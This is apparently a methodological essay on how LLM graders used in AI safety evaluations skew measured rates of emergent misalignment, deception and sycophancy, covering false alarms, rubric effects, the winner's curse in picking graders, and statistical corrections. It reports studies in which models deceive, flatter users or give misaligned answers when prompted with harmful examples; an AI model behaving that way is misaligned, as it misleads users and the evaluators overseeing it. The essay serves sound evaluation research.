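When unsafe answers are rare, most of the flagged answers are false alarms. At a true rate of 3%, the grader's verdicts are right 95% of the time, but its reported rate is more than twice the true one. A second target with twice as many unsafe answers has a reported rate only a third higher. At a true rate of 30%, false alarms and missed unsafe answers nearly cancel out, so the reported rate is almost exact even though the grader still mislabels some answers.

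Most of the emergent misalignment rates Gupta and colleagues report are under 10%, where false alarms matter most. A difference of 4 or 5 percentage points between two graders' false alarm rates would be enough to explain the gap between 3.72% and 8.02%.

Older safety tools can have larger errors than language models. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also tested Detoxify and Perspective API, two widely used toxicity classifiers. On the 1-to-7 scale, Detoxify rated sentences 1.03 points below the human average and Perspective API rated them 0.82 points below, while the language models' average rating was typically within 0.16 points of it. If the shortfall were the same for every sentence, a sentence that people rated 5.5 would get about 4.5 from Detoxify and fall below a cut-off of 5.

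Part of this gap may come from converting Perspective API's scores to a 1-to-7 scale, which treats them as degrees of toxicity. Each score is the probability that people would find a comment toxic. A mildly rude sentence and a vicious one could both have a probability near 1, and a slightly tactless one could have a probability near 0.

A grader can agree closely with human labels even when the benchmark doesn't measure the right thing. DeceptionBench, which tests whether models deceive people, has a reported 97.1% agreement between its grader and human labels. Gupta and colleagues found that in 27 of its 150 scenarios, at least one version of the prompt left out a fact that the target model needed.

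In one scenario, a client asks the target to show tax officials a certificate for a $50,000 donation. The grader's instructions state that no donation took place, but the target's prompt doesn't. A target that presents the certificate may be acting honestly, but the grader will still have grounds to label it deceptive. A human labeler with the same instructions would probably apply the same label. The reported deception rate would then be too high even though the grader had followed its instructions correctly.

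### Sycophancy in Gemini models

An audit of sycophancy in Gemini models shows that a rubric can affect how decisive a grader appears. The graders had a five-point scale, but the rubric described only three of the points, and the graders almost never used the other two.

Suppose a rubric describes only scores 1, 3 and 5 on a five-point scale, and the responses deserve equal numbers of each score from 1 to 5. The deserved scores have a standard deviation of 1.41. If a grader moves the 2s to 1 and the 4s to 5, the standard deviation rises to 1.79. If it moves the 2s and 4s to 3, the standard deviation falls to 1.26. The grader looks decisive in the first case and cautious in the second, although in both it has stopped using 2 and 4.

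The difference is easier to see with a cut-off. If a rating of 4 or above counts as sycophantic, the true rate is 40%. The grader that moves the 4s to 5 gives a rate of 40%, and the one that moves them to 3 gives a rate of 20%.

The audit also found that differences between responses explained 67.2% of the variance in the graders' votes. The rest came from sources such as noise and differences between graders. If those sources were independent across votes, the average of three votes would have a reliability of 3 × 0.672 / (1 + 2 × 0.672), or 0.86, and the average of five would have a reliability of 0.91.

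But the share would be just as high if the graders had all mistaken politeness for sycophancy. The figure also doesn't show how much the Gemini models differ from each other, because a single model's responses can vary a lot. Neither result shows whether a different grader would have changed the sycophancy rate or the order of the models.

### Severity, definition or decisiveness?

When one grader reports a higher rate than another, it may be more severe, more decisive, or using a different definition. The rate alone can't distinguish these. In this invented example, graders score the same five answers for alignment from 0 to 100, and a score below 30 counts as misaligned:

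| Grader | Scores for answers 1 to 5 | Mean | Standard deviation | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20, 35, 50, 65, 80 | 50 | 21 | 20% |
| More severe | 10, 25, 40, 55, 70 | 40 | 21 | 40% |
| More decisive | 8, 29, 50, 71, 92 | 50 | 30 | 40% |
| Different definition | 20, 65, 25, 60, 80 | 50 | 23 | 40% |

All three alternative graders double the rate. The severe grader lowers every score by 10 points. The decisive grader moves every score 40% further from 50, lowering scores below 50 and raising those above it. The grader that uses a different definition ranks the answers in a different order. To tell these graders apart, a researcher needs the scores of individual answers, including those far from the cut-off.

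Gupta and colleagues published rates only for the bottom of the scale. With unpopular tastes, 38% of the answers that GPT-5 mini scored at 30 or below were at exactly 30, compared with 61% for GPT-4o mini. GPT-5 mini therefore placed a larger share of these answers clearly below the cut-off, as either a more decisive or a more severe grader would. Its scores for good answers would help show which it was, since a more decisive grader would score them higher than GPT-4o mini did and a more severe one would score them lower.

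The grading prompt may also have encouraged harsh grades. It begins with a warning that the target might be harmful to humans and ends with an instruction not to miss any harmful cases. Both graders had the same prompt, but it may have affected one more than the other.

Domingues and colleagues also tested how much definitions matter by keeping the same two graders and changing what they measured. In addition to their eight behaviors, they used the eight open-ended questions from the original work on emergent misalignment. The two measures ranked the eight models similarly, with a correlation of 0.88, compared with 1.00 when only the grader changed. But they put 21% of the pairs of training datasets in opposite orders. Training on insecure code produced a misalignment rate of 0.00 on the open-ended questions but raised discrimination by 0.18 on the other measure. In this study, the choice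 of questions and behaviors affected the conclusions more than the choice between the two graders.

Few studies isolate decisiveness, and none of these comparisons used two graders that differed only in decisiveness. Two come close by keeping the same model and changing how it expresses its score. Domingues and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B grade answers from 0 to 9 and from 0 to 100. Only 3.1% of its verdicts on misalignment changed, and its agreement with the human labels was almost the same (0.75 and 0.74). The effect was larger when Gupta and colleagues compared written and probability-weighted scores, with the legal rate moving from 26.87% to 32.71%. But both changes mainly affect how finely a grader can score, not how far its scores are from the middle.

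A change in decisiveness alone could still alter a ranking of target models. Suppose target X's three answers all score 35, and target Y's score 20, 60 and 60. If scores below 30 count as misaligned, none of X's answers are misaligned and one of Y's is. A grader that moves every score 50% further from 50 would give X three scores of 27.5 and Y scores of 5, 65 and 65. All three of X's answers would then count as misaligned, but only one of Y's. Ranked by mean score, X would be the less aligned model both times.

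## What bias comes from choosing a grader after seeing its ratings?

If changing the grader can double a misalignment rate or reorder the target models, a researcher who has already run several graders can pick a result by picking a grader. This can happen without any intent to mislead, because someone who expects target X to be more sycophantic than target Y may sincerely believe the grader showing the biggest difference is the most sensitive.

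The risk depends on what the researcher looks at before choosing:

| Selection rule | What the researcher compares | Does the hypothesis leak into the choice? |
|---|---|---|
| Spread on unrelated pilot items | How widely each grader rates some old transcripts | No |
| Spread on the study's own items | How widely each grader rates all of X's and Y's transcripts together | Partly |
| Separation between conditions | The gap between X's and Y's average ratings | Yes |
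| Agreement with human labels | How well each grader matches people on a labeled sample | Not directly |

Choosing a grader by the spread of its ratings on unrelated items can still go wrong, because it may favor a grader whose ratings are noisy or stretched across the scale. But if X and Y are really alike, a grader chosen this way is no more likely than any other to make X look worse.

If a grader's spread is measured on the study's own transcripts, it includes the gap between targets that the study is meant to measure. With equal numbers of transcripts from two targets, the variance of all the ratings is the average variance within each target plus a quarter of the squared gap between their means. In the first section's example table, grader B's variance of 9 consists of 2.75 within the targets and 6.25 from the 5-point gap between X and Y. Anyone who chose grader B for its spread was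 therefore mostly choosing it for that gap. Small gaps matter much less, and a gap of half a standard deviation adds only about 6% to the variance. The amount added is the same whichever target looks worse.

If the hypothesis is about the spread of ratings, choosing a grader for its decisiveness determines the result. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), an audit of models that label social-science texts, warns that one prompt may produce a neutral-looking distribution of opinions and another a polarized one. A researcher who studies polarization and chooses the second prompt because it is more decisive will find polarization because of that choice.

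### The winner's curse

Suppose ten equally good graders each estimate the difference between X and Y. The true difference is 0.5, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.2. Each grader is right on average, but the largest of ten draws from a normal distribution averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. A researcher who always reports the largest estimate will therefore report 0.5 + 1.54 × 0.2, or about 0.81, on average, an overestimate that statisticians call the winner's curse.

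The usual error bars don't account for this bias. A 95% interval around the largest of the ten estimates contains the true difference only 78% of the time. If X and Y are the same, a single grader has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant difference in the expected direction, but the chance that at least one of ten does is 22%.

Trying fewer graders reduces the bias only slowly. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives multipliers of 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen. With these multipliers, the largest estimate would average 0.71 for four candidates and 0.85 for sixteen.

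The rule also favors noisy graders. Suppose five of the ten have an error of 0.1 and the other five an error of 0.3. The largest estimate averages 0.62 among the precise five and 0.85 among the noisy five, so the researcher will usually choose a noisy one.

In practice the errors aren't fully independent, because all the graders read the same transcripts. If those transcripts make the difference look 0.1 larger than it is, all ten estimates rise by 0.1 and the largest averages 0.91. This shared error doesn't affect which grader gives the largest estimate, so it adds nothing to the inflation of 0.31. But comparing or averaging graders can't remove it, and only more transcripts would reduce it. The average of all ten graders, for example, would avoid the winner's curse but still come to 0.6.

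The inflation is smaller if the graders share part of the original 0.2, because selection acts only on each grader's own error. Hu and Tang studied programs that rewrite their own instructions and keep whichever version scores best. In their experiments, each version's own error made up roughly 44% to 60% of the error variance. If graders too shared half of their error variance, the largest of the ten estimates would average 0.72.

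Hu and Tang also measured how much selection inflated the scores. When the programs reused the same 16 test items to choose each version, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on new items. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 items not used for selection removed the average bias in the reported gain, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

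New transcripts remove less of the bias when the researcher is choosing among graders, because a grader may consistently rate one target higher. Suppose half the variance of each grader's own error comes from the particular transcripts and half from a stable tendency to rate X or Y higher. If the researcher picks the grader with the largest of ten estimates and has it rate new transcripts, the new estimate will average about 0.65, still well above 0.5, because that tendency carries over to the new transcripts.

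Another way to avoid the curse is to keep every grader. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) compared keeping only the most accurate graders with keeping all of them and using labeled examples to calibrate their combined verdict. Keeping all of them gave better probabilities in nearly every comparison.

### When the wider gap comes from the worse grader

Random grading errors shrink the measured gap between two groups, so a more accurate grader may well show a larger one. This is a reasonable argument for preferring the grader with the larger gap, but errors that fall mainly on one group can also enlarge the gap.

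Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated both kinds of error in a drug study where the true effect on side effects was 1.0:

| Simulated grader | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Makes errors at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses side effects mostly in treated patients | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses side effects mostly in untreated patients | 93.8% | 1.43 |

A researcher would pick the third grader whether they chose by largest effect or by highest accuracy. The least accurate grader came closest to the truth, by a small margin.

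Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) had this problem with real graders in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* They gave nine models sets of facts to turn into sentences, some of which they had altered to be false. They expected the models to be less faithful to facts that contradicted what the models had learned. On a faithfulness scale from 1 to 5, the grader DeepSeek V4 Pro rated the sentences from altered facts 0.177 points lower than those from true facts. With Kimi K3 as the grader, the difference was only 0.049.

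Choosing the grader by separation would have favored DeepSeek and the expected result. But DeepSeek agreed less with human labels than Kimi did (a weighted kappa of 0.555 versus 0.712). On a second sample, which Kochelka and colleagues had not used to tune the grading prompt, DeepSeek's kappa fell to 0.350, while Kimi's was nearly unchanged at 0.711. They chose Kimi and concluded that the effect was weak. They thank anonymous reviewers for pushing them to use a better grader.

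Even Kimi's small gap may not be real. Kimi's ratings were 0.35 points higher than people's when the facts were true and 0.16 points higher when the facts were altered. That 0.19-point difference is about four times as large as the effect Kimi was used to measure.

### The LLM hacking study

The largest test of how model choice affects research conclusions comes from social science, where researchers use language models to label texts such as tweets and party manifestos. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) defines "LLM hacking" as any wrong conclusion that results from the choice of model, prompt or settings, whether deliberate or accidental.

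They collected 37 labeling tasks from 21 datasets and had 18 models label the texts with five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing two groups of texts. For example, one tested whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they ran the same regression on human labels and on a model's labels. They counted the result from the model's labels as wrong if it didn't match the result from the human labels on whether the groups differed significantly or in which direction.

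These are the results for some of the models, with randomly assigned labels for comparison:

| Source of labels | Overall risk of a wrong conclusion | False positives | Missed differences | Reversed differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50% | 26% | 59% | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 29% | 37% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32% | 26% | 32% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 26% | 32% | 4% |
| Random labels | 53% | 8% | 93% | 4% |

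The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a significant difference in the human labels. Larger models missed and reversed fewer differences, but they produced about as many false positives as the smallest model. Random labels produced far fewer false positives, close to the 5% that a significance test allows. Most of the models' false positives must therefore come from errors that affect one group of texts more than the other, as in Yang and Wang's simulation.

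Deliberately choosing the model and prompt made wrong conclusions much easier to reach. For 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. Where the human labels did show a significant difference, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one reversed it in 68.3%.

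Baumann and colleagues repeated the count with only the seven best models, since a reviewer might object to a one-billion-parameter model. False positives were still possible for 69.7% of hypotheses. The average false positive rate of those seven models was about 27%, so choosing freely among them and their prompts multiplied the risk by about two and a half. If the errors of different models and prompts had been independent, some combination would have produced a false positive for almost every hypothesis. The lower figure suggests that the models and prompts share many of their errors.

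Good agreement with human labels gave only limited protection against wrong conclusions. In one task, some combinations of model and prompt had an F1 score of 93% but led to the wrong conclusion half the time. Choosing whichever model best matched a human-labeled sample reduced the overall risk of a wrong conclusion by only about 4 percentage points compared with always using GPT-4o.

Some of these "wrong" conclusions are less serious than they sound. Error rates were highest, at close to 70%, when the result with human labels was near the significance threshold. Two almost identical results can fall on opposite sides of that threshold, and a second set of human labels might also have moved the result across it. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that their reference results are estimates too, although their robustness checks gave similar risks. The models are also from 2025 or earlier.

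The study also found that using 100 human labels alone kept false positives to around 10%. That comparison favors human labels because those 100 were drawn from the same labels that defined the right answer.

### Replications and replies

Yang and Wang found similar effects when they had eight models re-grade the texts from two published studies. The first was a trial of a reading program with 5,494 pupils, in which human graders' essay scores had shown an effect of 0.44. All eight models' scores also showed a significant benefit, but the estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. The model whose scores correlated most with the human scores, gpt-oss-120b at 0.73, produced only a modest estimate. Gemma 3 27B, with a correlation of 0.65, came closest to the human estimate. Choosing the model with the largest estimate would have worked best here, apparently because all eight understated the effect.

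The second study had found that Russian state television mentioned officials more often in good economic news than in bad. Two of the eight models gave the opposite result, so a researcher who chose the largest estimate would have reached the opposite conclusion from one who chose the smallest.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, avoided human labels by using questions with known answers. In one task, 20 models had to say whether each of 100 peer reviews was AI-generated. The reviews were from 2020, so presumably none were. In the other task, the models compared 100 pairs of food diaries and said which day had fewer calories. The second day had fewer about half the time. Thomas and colleagues tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings with each model and counted a "hack" if the model labeled at least 3% of the reviews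 as AI-generated or chose the second day at least 53% of the time.

When they tried the same combination on the next model released, the hack failed in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries. In a preregistered run, it failed in six of seven.

This is what the winner's curse predicts, but the diary result is weak evidence of how easily a researcher could manufacture a convincing finding. Coin flips would pass the 53% mark about 31% of the time. In the published results, 44 of the 184 usable combinations (24%) passed it. The carry-over rate was 27%, so a combination that had "hacked" one model was hardly more likely than any other to hack the next. With 100 pairs, statistical significance would require about 59%, which only two combinations reached.

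The human labels may also be the wrong standard. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) labeled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies themselves and had 13 models do the same. Recent models agreed with the three researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other, and the models disagreed most on the texts that also divided people. Some of the errors in the LLM hacking study may therefore be defensible readings of ambiguous texts.

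Baumann and colleagues tried to prevent this by removing texts on which the human labelers disagreed. They also found no link between human agreement on a task and the risk of a wrong conclusion. But after filtering, most of the tasks with a known agreement score had perfect agreement, which left little variation to test. Many texts also had only one human label, so nobody knows whether a second person would have agreed.

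### Selecting on agreement

Choosing a grader by its agreement with people also introduces bias when people disagree for good reasons. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* shows how this could happen with the Thai bar exam answer that examiners marked 1, 7 and 8. The answer reached the right conclusion but didn't name the section of the law that decided the case. The marking rules give 0 or 1 for a right conclusion with "unusable" reasoning and 7 or 8 for one with "good" reasoning, but they don't specify which applies when that section is missing.

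The same dispute arose over three of the 15 answers that all three examiners marked. On those three, a grader that gave exactly the strict examiner's marks would be 3.7 points from the examiners' average, compared with 0.9 for Claude Opus 4.6. On the other twelve, the two would be about equally close, at 0.78 and 0.75. Selecting graders by agreement with the average would therefore eliminate the strict grader solely because of the disputed answers, even though its marks reflect a qualified examiner's reading. The comparison also favors the strict grader, because the strict examiner's marks are part of the average.

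This argument is inferred from the marks. The study did not run such a selection, and all three disputed answers were to one question. There were also few models to eliminate, since 22 of the 26 language models tested were close to the majority's reading. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came near the strict one, giving the disputed answers 1, 0.5 and 5.5.

Preferring the majority's reading biases a comparison between targets if disputed cases are more common for one of them. Suppose people disagree about whether a target that gives way after a long argument is sycophantic or open-minded. If target X gives way like this more often than target Y, the choice of reading may decide which one looks worse.

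High overall agreement can also hide an error that affects only one condition. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives an invented example of a grader whose ratings had an intraclass correlation of 0.83 with people's. The ratings showed no difference between two system prompts only because the grader's length bias affected the two prompts' answers differently. Correcting for that bias with human labels revealed a benefit.

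Thomas and colleagues add that adjusting a grader to match human labels gives the researcher more choices to exploit. The researcher can try several prompts or measures of agreement and stop when the study's result looks right.

*Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed financial language models, guarded against this bias fairly well. One author labeled 504 answers without seeing either grader's verdicts or which model version wrote each answer. After weighting, DeepSeek matched 91.4% of these labels and Claude Sonnet 5 matched 90.0%. The study chose DeepSeek partly because it was stricter, which worked against the improvement it reported. It then had Claude re-score every version, and the conclusions held.

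### Separation on known cases

A researcher can legitimately test whether a grader separates clearly sycophantic transcripts from clearly honest ones, if those transcripts are independent of the comparison between X and Y. A grader that can't tell them apart is useless for a study of sycophancy, and the researcher needs to find that out before relying on it.

The winner's curse still applies, but to the graders' scores on the known cases. The best of ten graders will probably look better on those cases than it really is, just as the 0.86 correlation of Bloom's grader, the highest of eleven, is probably a little too high. But a grader that was lucky on the known cases is no more likely to be lucky in the study. If the ten graders are equally good, the chosen grader's estimate of the difference between X and Y will still average 0.5.

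Using different transcripts to choose the grader is not enough to make the choice independent of the study's results. Suppose all the sycophantic examples come from X and all the honest ones from Y. A grader that rates X's style as sycophantic, whatever the content, will separate them perfectly, and will then rate X as more sycophantic in the study. The researcher can prevent this by including both kinds of example from each target, or by taking all the examples from other models.

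## How should a grader be chosen and its results reported?

A researcher can avoid many of these biases by deciding how to choose a grader before seeing its ratings of the study's transcripts. The place to start is what the ratings are for, because a grader can suit one use and fail at another:

| Use | What the grader has to get right | What matters less |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking target models | The order of the targets, with similar errors on each | Severity and slope |
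| Measuring a rate | How often it misses the behavior or raises a false alarm at the cut-off | Ratings far from the cut-off |
| Flagging cases for people to review | Putting the worst transcripts at the top | Severity, if people review a fixed number of cases |

In the first section's example table, grader A's gap between X and Y is closer to the gap in people's ratings. But with a cut-off of 7, only grader B's first run flags the three transcripts that people rated 7 or higher.

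### Labeling a sample

People then label a sample of transcripts without seeing any grader's ratings or which target model wrote them. The sample should include transcripts from every target model and across the whole rating scale, as well as cases that people are likely to dispute. A random sample may contain too few examples of a rare behavior. If 5% of transcripts are sycophantic, a random sample of 200 will include about ten sycophantic ones, and an estimate that the grader catches 90% of sycophantic transcripts would have a margin of error of about 19 percentage points.

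Adding transcripts that a grader has flagged to the human-labeled sample gives more examples of sycophancy, but the researcher then has to weight the transcripts. Suppose a grader flags 200 of 1,000 transcripts, and people label 100 flagged and 100 unflagged ones. Each labeled transcript represents two transcripts if it was flagged and eight if it wasn't. If the grader flags 90% of sycophantic transcripts and leaves 90% of the others unflagged, a researcher who ignores the weights will estimate these figures at 97% and 69%.

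At least two people should label each transcript independently, even though this doubles the cost, because their agreement shows how far the labels can be trusted. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, the best grader on one set of answers had a kappa of 0.753 with people, compared with 0.920 between people, so graders still had room to improve. On another set, the best grader's kappa with people was 0.620, but the kappa between people was only 0.562, which makes those labels a poor basis for choosing between two good graders.

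### When more than one label is acceptable

Researchers usually make people pick one label for each item, even when two would be reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can lead to choosing a worse grader, because people and graders may resolve the same ambiguity differently.

Suppose people label 100 answers as toxic or not toxic. Only one label is reasonable for 60 of the answers, and either is reasonable for the other 40. When people have to choose one label, they call all 40 "not toxic". Grader P gets the 60 clear answers right but calls the 40 ambiguous ones "toxic". Grader Q agrees with people on the ambiguous answers but gets 20 of the clear ones wrong. P therefore matches 60% of the human labels and Q matches 80%. If people had marked every reasonable label, all of P's labels would have been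 acceptable, while Q's would still have been acceptable only 80% of the time.

Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. In the worst case, graders selected using forced-choice labels performed 31% worse than graders selected using sets of acceptable labels.

For yes-or-no questions, Guerdan and colleagues suggest collecting the same information more simply by adding a "maybe" option and telling people to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. Either method takes people more time, and they can still overlook an acceptable label. If they accept almost every label, the test becomes too easy and no longer separates good graders from bad ones. Researchers must also decide how ambiguous answers count toward a rate, for example by counting an answer as toxic if at least half of the people consider that label reasonable.

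### Which candidates to try

The candidates should include a plain rubric in a single prompt, because more elaborate methods often do worse. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, compared five grading methods on four expert-graded benchmarks, using five language models. The plain rubric gave the largest and most consistent improvement, reducing normalized average error by 9 to 25 percentage points.

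Splitting the rubric into separate criteria consistently did worse than simpler methods. Having a model write the grading prompt, or optimizing the prompt automatically, often added noise or fitted the prompt too closely to artificial test data. Giving the grader a checklist sometimes helped when the grader was a small model or the task had many criteria.

In several cases the single rubric was at least as accurate as people without expert knowledge, at less than a thousandth of the cost. RAND's full report describes this human comparison as a small, preliminary pilot. The study also measured average error, which can favor a grader that stays near the middle of the scale, so a researcher who needs a ranking should check correlations as well. Still, a simple method also lowers the risk of selecting a lucky result, because each extra prompt adds another chance to do so.

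### Testing the candidates

A single agreement score combines faults that need different repairs, so it is better to estimate each one separately:

| Fault | How to estimate it | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Average difference from the human labels | Add or subtract a constant |
| Stretching or compression | Slope of the human labels against the grader's ratings | Rescale the ratings |
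| Run-to-run noise | Repeated ratings of the same transcripts | Average several runs |
| Errors at the cut-off | Share of cases the grader misses, and share of other items it wrongly flags | Correct the rate |
| Mistakes that recur on every run | Disagreement with people that remains after rescaling and averaging | A better prompt or grader |

The researcher should calculate these for each target model too, because errors that differ between targets can change the ranking.

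The labels used to choose a grader shouldn't also be used to estimate its errors, because of the winner's curse. With 300 labeled transcripts, a researcher could use half to revise the prompts and pick a grader, then use the other half to measure the chosen grader's errors. Splitting the labels reduces precision. If each half contains 50 sycophantic transcripts, a grader that catches 88% of them can't be reliably distinguished from one that catches 92%. A rule set in advance, such as taking the cheaper of two close candidates, prevents the researcher from choosing between them based on the study's results.

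### Rescaling the ratings

If a grader stretches or compresses its ratings, the researcher can fit a line that predicts the human rating from the grader's:

rescaled rating = average human rating + *b* × (rating − grader's average)

The best value of *b* is the correlation between the two sets of ratings, multiplied by the human standard deviation and divided by the grader's. For the two graders in the example table, this gives:

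| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| *b* | 2 | 0.47 |
| Average error before rescaling | 1.00 | 1.75 |
| Average error after rescaling | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Transcripts rated 7 or above after rescaling | 2 | 3 |

Both graders are now much closer to the human raters, who rated three transcripts at 7 or above. The errors on new transcripts would be larger, because the cutoff was chosen and tested on the same eight transcripts.

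Rescaling can reverse stretching and compression because they change every rating by a known rule, but it can't remove noise, which follows no such rule. Grader B's drop from 9 to 6 on transcript 1, for example, becomes a drop from 7.9 to 6.5, which still crosses the cut-off. A smaller *b* shrinks the noise and the real differences between transcripts by the same factor. Rescaling can't break ties either, so grader A's four 5s all become 6s.

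Random errors in the human labels make the line less precise but don't bias its slope, as they would in the usual test for compression, which predicts the grader's ratings from the human ones. Using the line on new material is a bigger risk. The line pulls uncertain ratings toward the average of the labeled sample, so it will underrate a target model much more sycophantic than those in the sample.

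### Keeping "cannot assess" apart from the midpoint

The rubric should define the middle rating and offer "cannot assess" as a separate answer. Otherwise, when a grader picks the middle rating because it lacks information, rescaling will convert that rating into a moderate sycophancy score.

In the blog post *llm as judge both ways* (2025), a search engineer had a language model pick which of two furniture products better fitted a search. When the model could answer "I don't know", the choices it did make were more accurate, but it left many more pairs unlabeled. Some graders also give this answer on items they could have judged, which a risk-coverage curve can reveal.

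People can label a random sample of the items the grader skipped. Suppose a grader skips 100 of 1,000 transcripts. If 10% of the other 900 are sycophantic, and people find that 40% of a sample of the skipped ones are, the overall rate is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 40%, or 13%. Dropping the skipped transcripts would have given 10%.

### Correcting a measured rate

A grader's sensitivity is the share of real cases it flags, and its specificity is the share of other items it correctly leaves unflagged. If a researcher knows both, a formula that epidemiologists published in 1978 gives the true rate:

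true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a grader flags 20% of transcripts and its sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9, the true rate of sycophancy is (0.2 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.9 − 1), or 0.1 / 0.8, which is 12.5%. At that rate, 125 of every 1,000 transcripts are sycophantic. The grader flags about 112 of those and wrongly flags about 88 of the other 875, for a total of 200, or 20%.

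*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends this correction because it still works when the behavior is more common in the labeled sample than in the study. Other corrections can fail in that case, including a popular one that adds the average difference between human and grader labels to the observed rate. If half of the labeled transcripts are sycophantic, a grader with both figures at 0.9 makes equal numbers of errors in each direction, so the average difference is zero and the correction leaves the rate at 20%.

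The same approach extends to scales with more than two categories. In a simulation, Lee and colleagues had a grader with central tendency sort 1,000 papers into six categories, from "strong reject" to "strong accept". It put 312 in "weak accept" on average, when the true number was 250, and the correction brought this down to 265. But the corrected counts were much noisier. In the neighboring "weak reject" category, they varied by about 37 papers between simulated studies, while the uncorrected average was off by only 22. A researcher with 200 labels, as in the simulation, would often do better to merge some categories before applying the correction.

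### The added uncertainty

The correction has to use estimates of sensitivity and specificity, and an ordinary error bar leaves out the uncertainty in those estimates. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2026) makes a similar point about grading without human labels, where researchers usually account for the uncertainty from sampling items but not for their uncertainty about the grader.

Lee and colleagues give a formula for the variance of the corrected rate:

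variance = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)² × *q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + *θ*² × *q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)²

Here *p* is the observed rate among *n* transcripts and *θ* is the corrected rate. Specificity is *q*₀, estimated from *m*₀ labeled transcripts without the behavior, and sensitivity is *q*₁, estimated from *m*₁ labeled transcripts with it.

In the worked case, suppose the study has 1,000 transcripts and the researcher has 100 labels of each kind. An ordinary 95% interval for the observed rate runs from 17.5% to 22.5%, which doesn't even include the true rate of 12.5%. The interval for the corrected rate runs from about 5% to 20%. (Lee and colleagues also adjust the interval for small samples, which shifts it slightly.)

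About 80% of the uncertainty before the final division comes from estimating specificity, because most of the transcripts aren't sycophantic. Using 160 labels for non-sycophantic transcripts and 40 for sycophantic ones would reduce the margin from about 7.2 to 6.1 points. Lee and colleagues recommend starting with about ten labels of each kind, then using the results to decide how to split the rest.

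Sometimes it is better not to use the grader. If people labeled 200 random transcripts and the researcher reported only their rate, the margin of error would be about 4.6 points. With sensitivity and specificity both at 0.9, the corrected rate is more precise than human labels alone only when the true rate is between about 17% and 83%, even if the grader labels unlimited transcripts. With both at 0.95, the range widens to between about 6% and 94%.

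Lee and colleagues tested seven recent graders on Chatbot Arena votes. None was accurate enough for the correction to beat human labels alone, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. The correction also makes more sense in a study of many target models, because the same 200 labels can serve all of them if the grader's errors are similar on each. Using human labels alone would require a new sample for every target.

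### When the correction fails

A weak grader makes the correction unstable. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.6, the correction's denominator (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) is 0.2, so an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes an error of five points in the corrected rate. If both are 0.5, the grader is guessing and no correction can help.

The formula can also give negative rates for rare behaviors. If the observed rate is 8% and specificity is 0.9, it gives −2.5%. Lee and colleagues replace negative values with zero, but a zero obtained this way doesn't show that the behavior never occurs. The specificity estimate may be slightly too low, or the grader may raise fewer false alarms in the study than it did on the labeled sample.

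The most serious failure occurs when a grader's error rates in the study differ from those on the labeled sample. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, which studies how harmful text in a prompt can make a model misbehave on unrelated questions. Their grader, Claude Opus 4.8, had a sensitivity of 85.1% and a specificity of 98.9% on 320 answers that people had labeled. In a separate experiment, they told Gemini to continue the pattern of earlier harmful answers. A human rater judged all 11 sampled answers misaligned, but the grader flagged only two of them.

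The sample deliberately included difficult cases, so the grader's sensitivity in that experiment was probably higher than two in eleven (18%). By the grader's labels, the instruction raised Gemini's misalignment rate by about 45 points, which would be impossible at 18% sensitivity. Correcting that difference with the figures from the 320 answers, by dividing by 0.84, gives about 54 points. The human labels suggest a much larger effect, since the rater judged none of the eight sampled answers given without the instruction to be misaligned. The rater could still confirm the direction of the effect, but the correction couldn't recover its size.

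A researcher can reduce this problem by labeling transcripts from every condition. Lee and colleagues also suggest estimating errors separately for groups such as short and long answers, correcting each group's rate, and then combining the corrected rates. Both methods require more labels.

Finally, the formula treats the human labels as correct. It estimates the rate the same people would have reported if they had labeled every transcript, including any mistakes they would have made.

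### Estimating grader effects along with the result

Instead of testing a grader first and correcting its results later, a researcher can estimate both in one statistical model. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, describe a way to do this that they developed at the UK AI Security Institute. Their model places each rating on a hidden continuous scale:

position = overall average + grader effect + target effect

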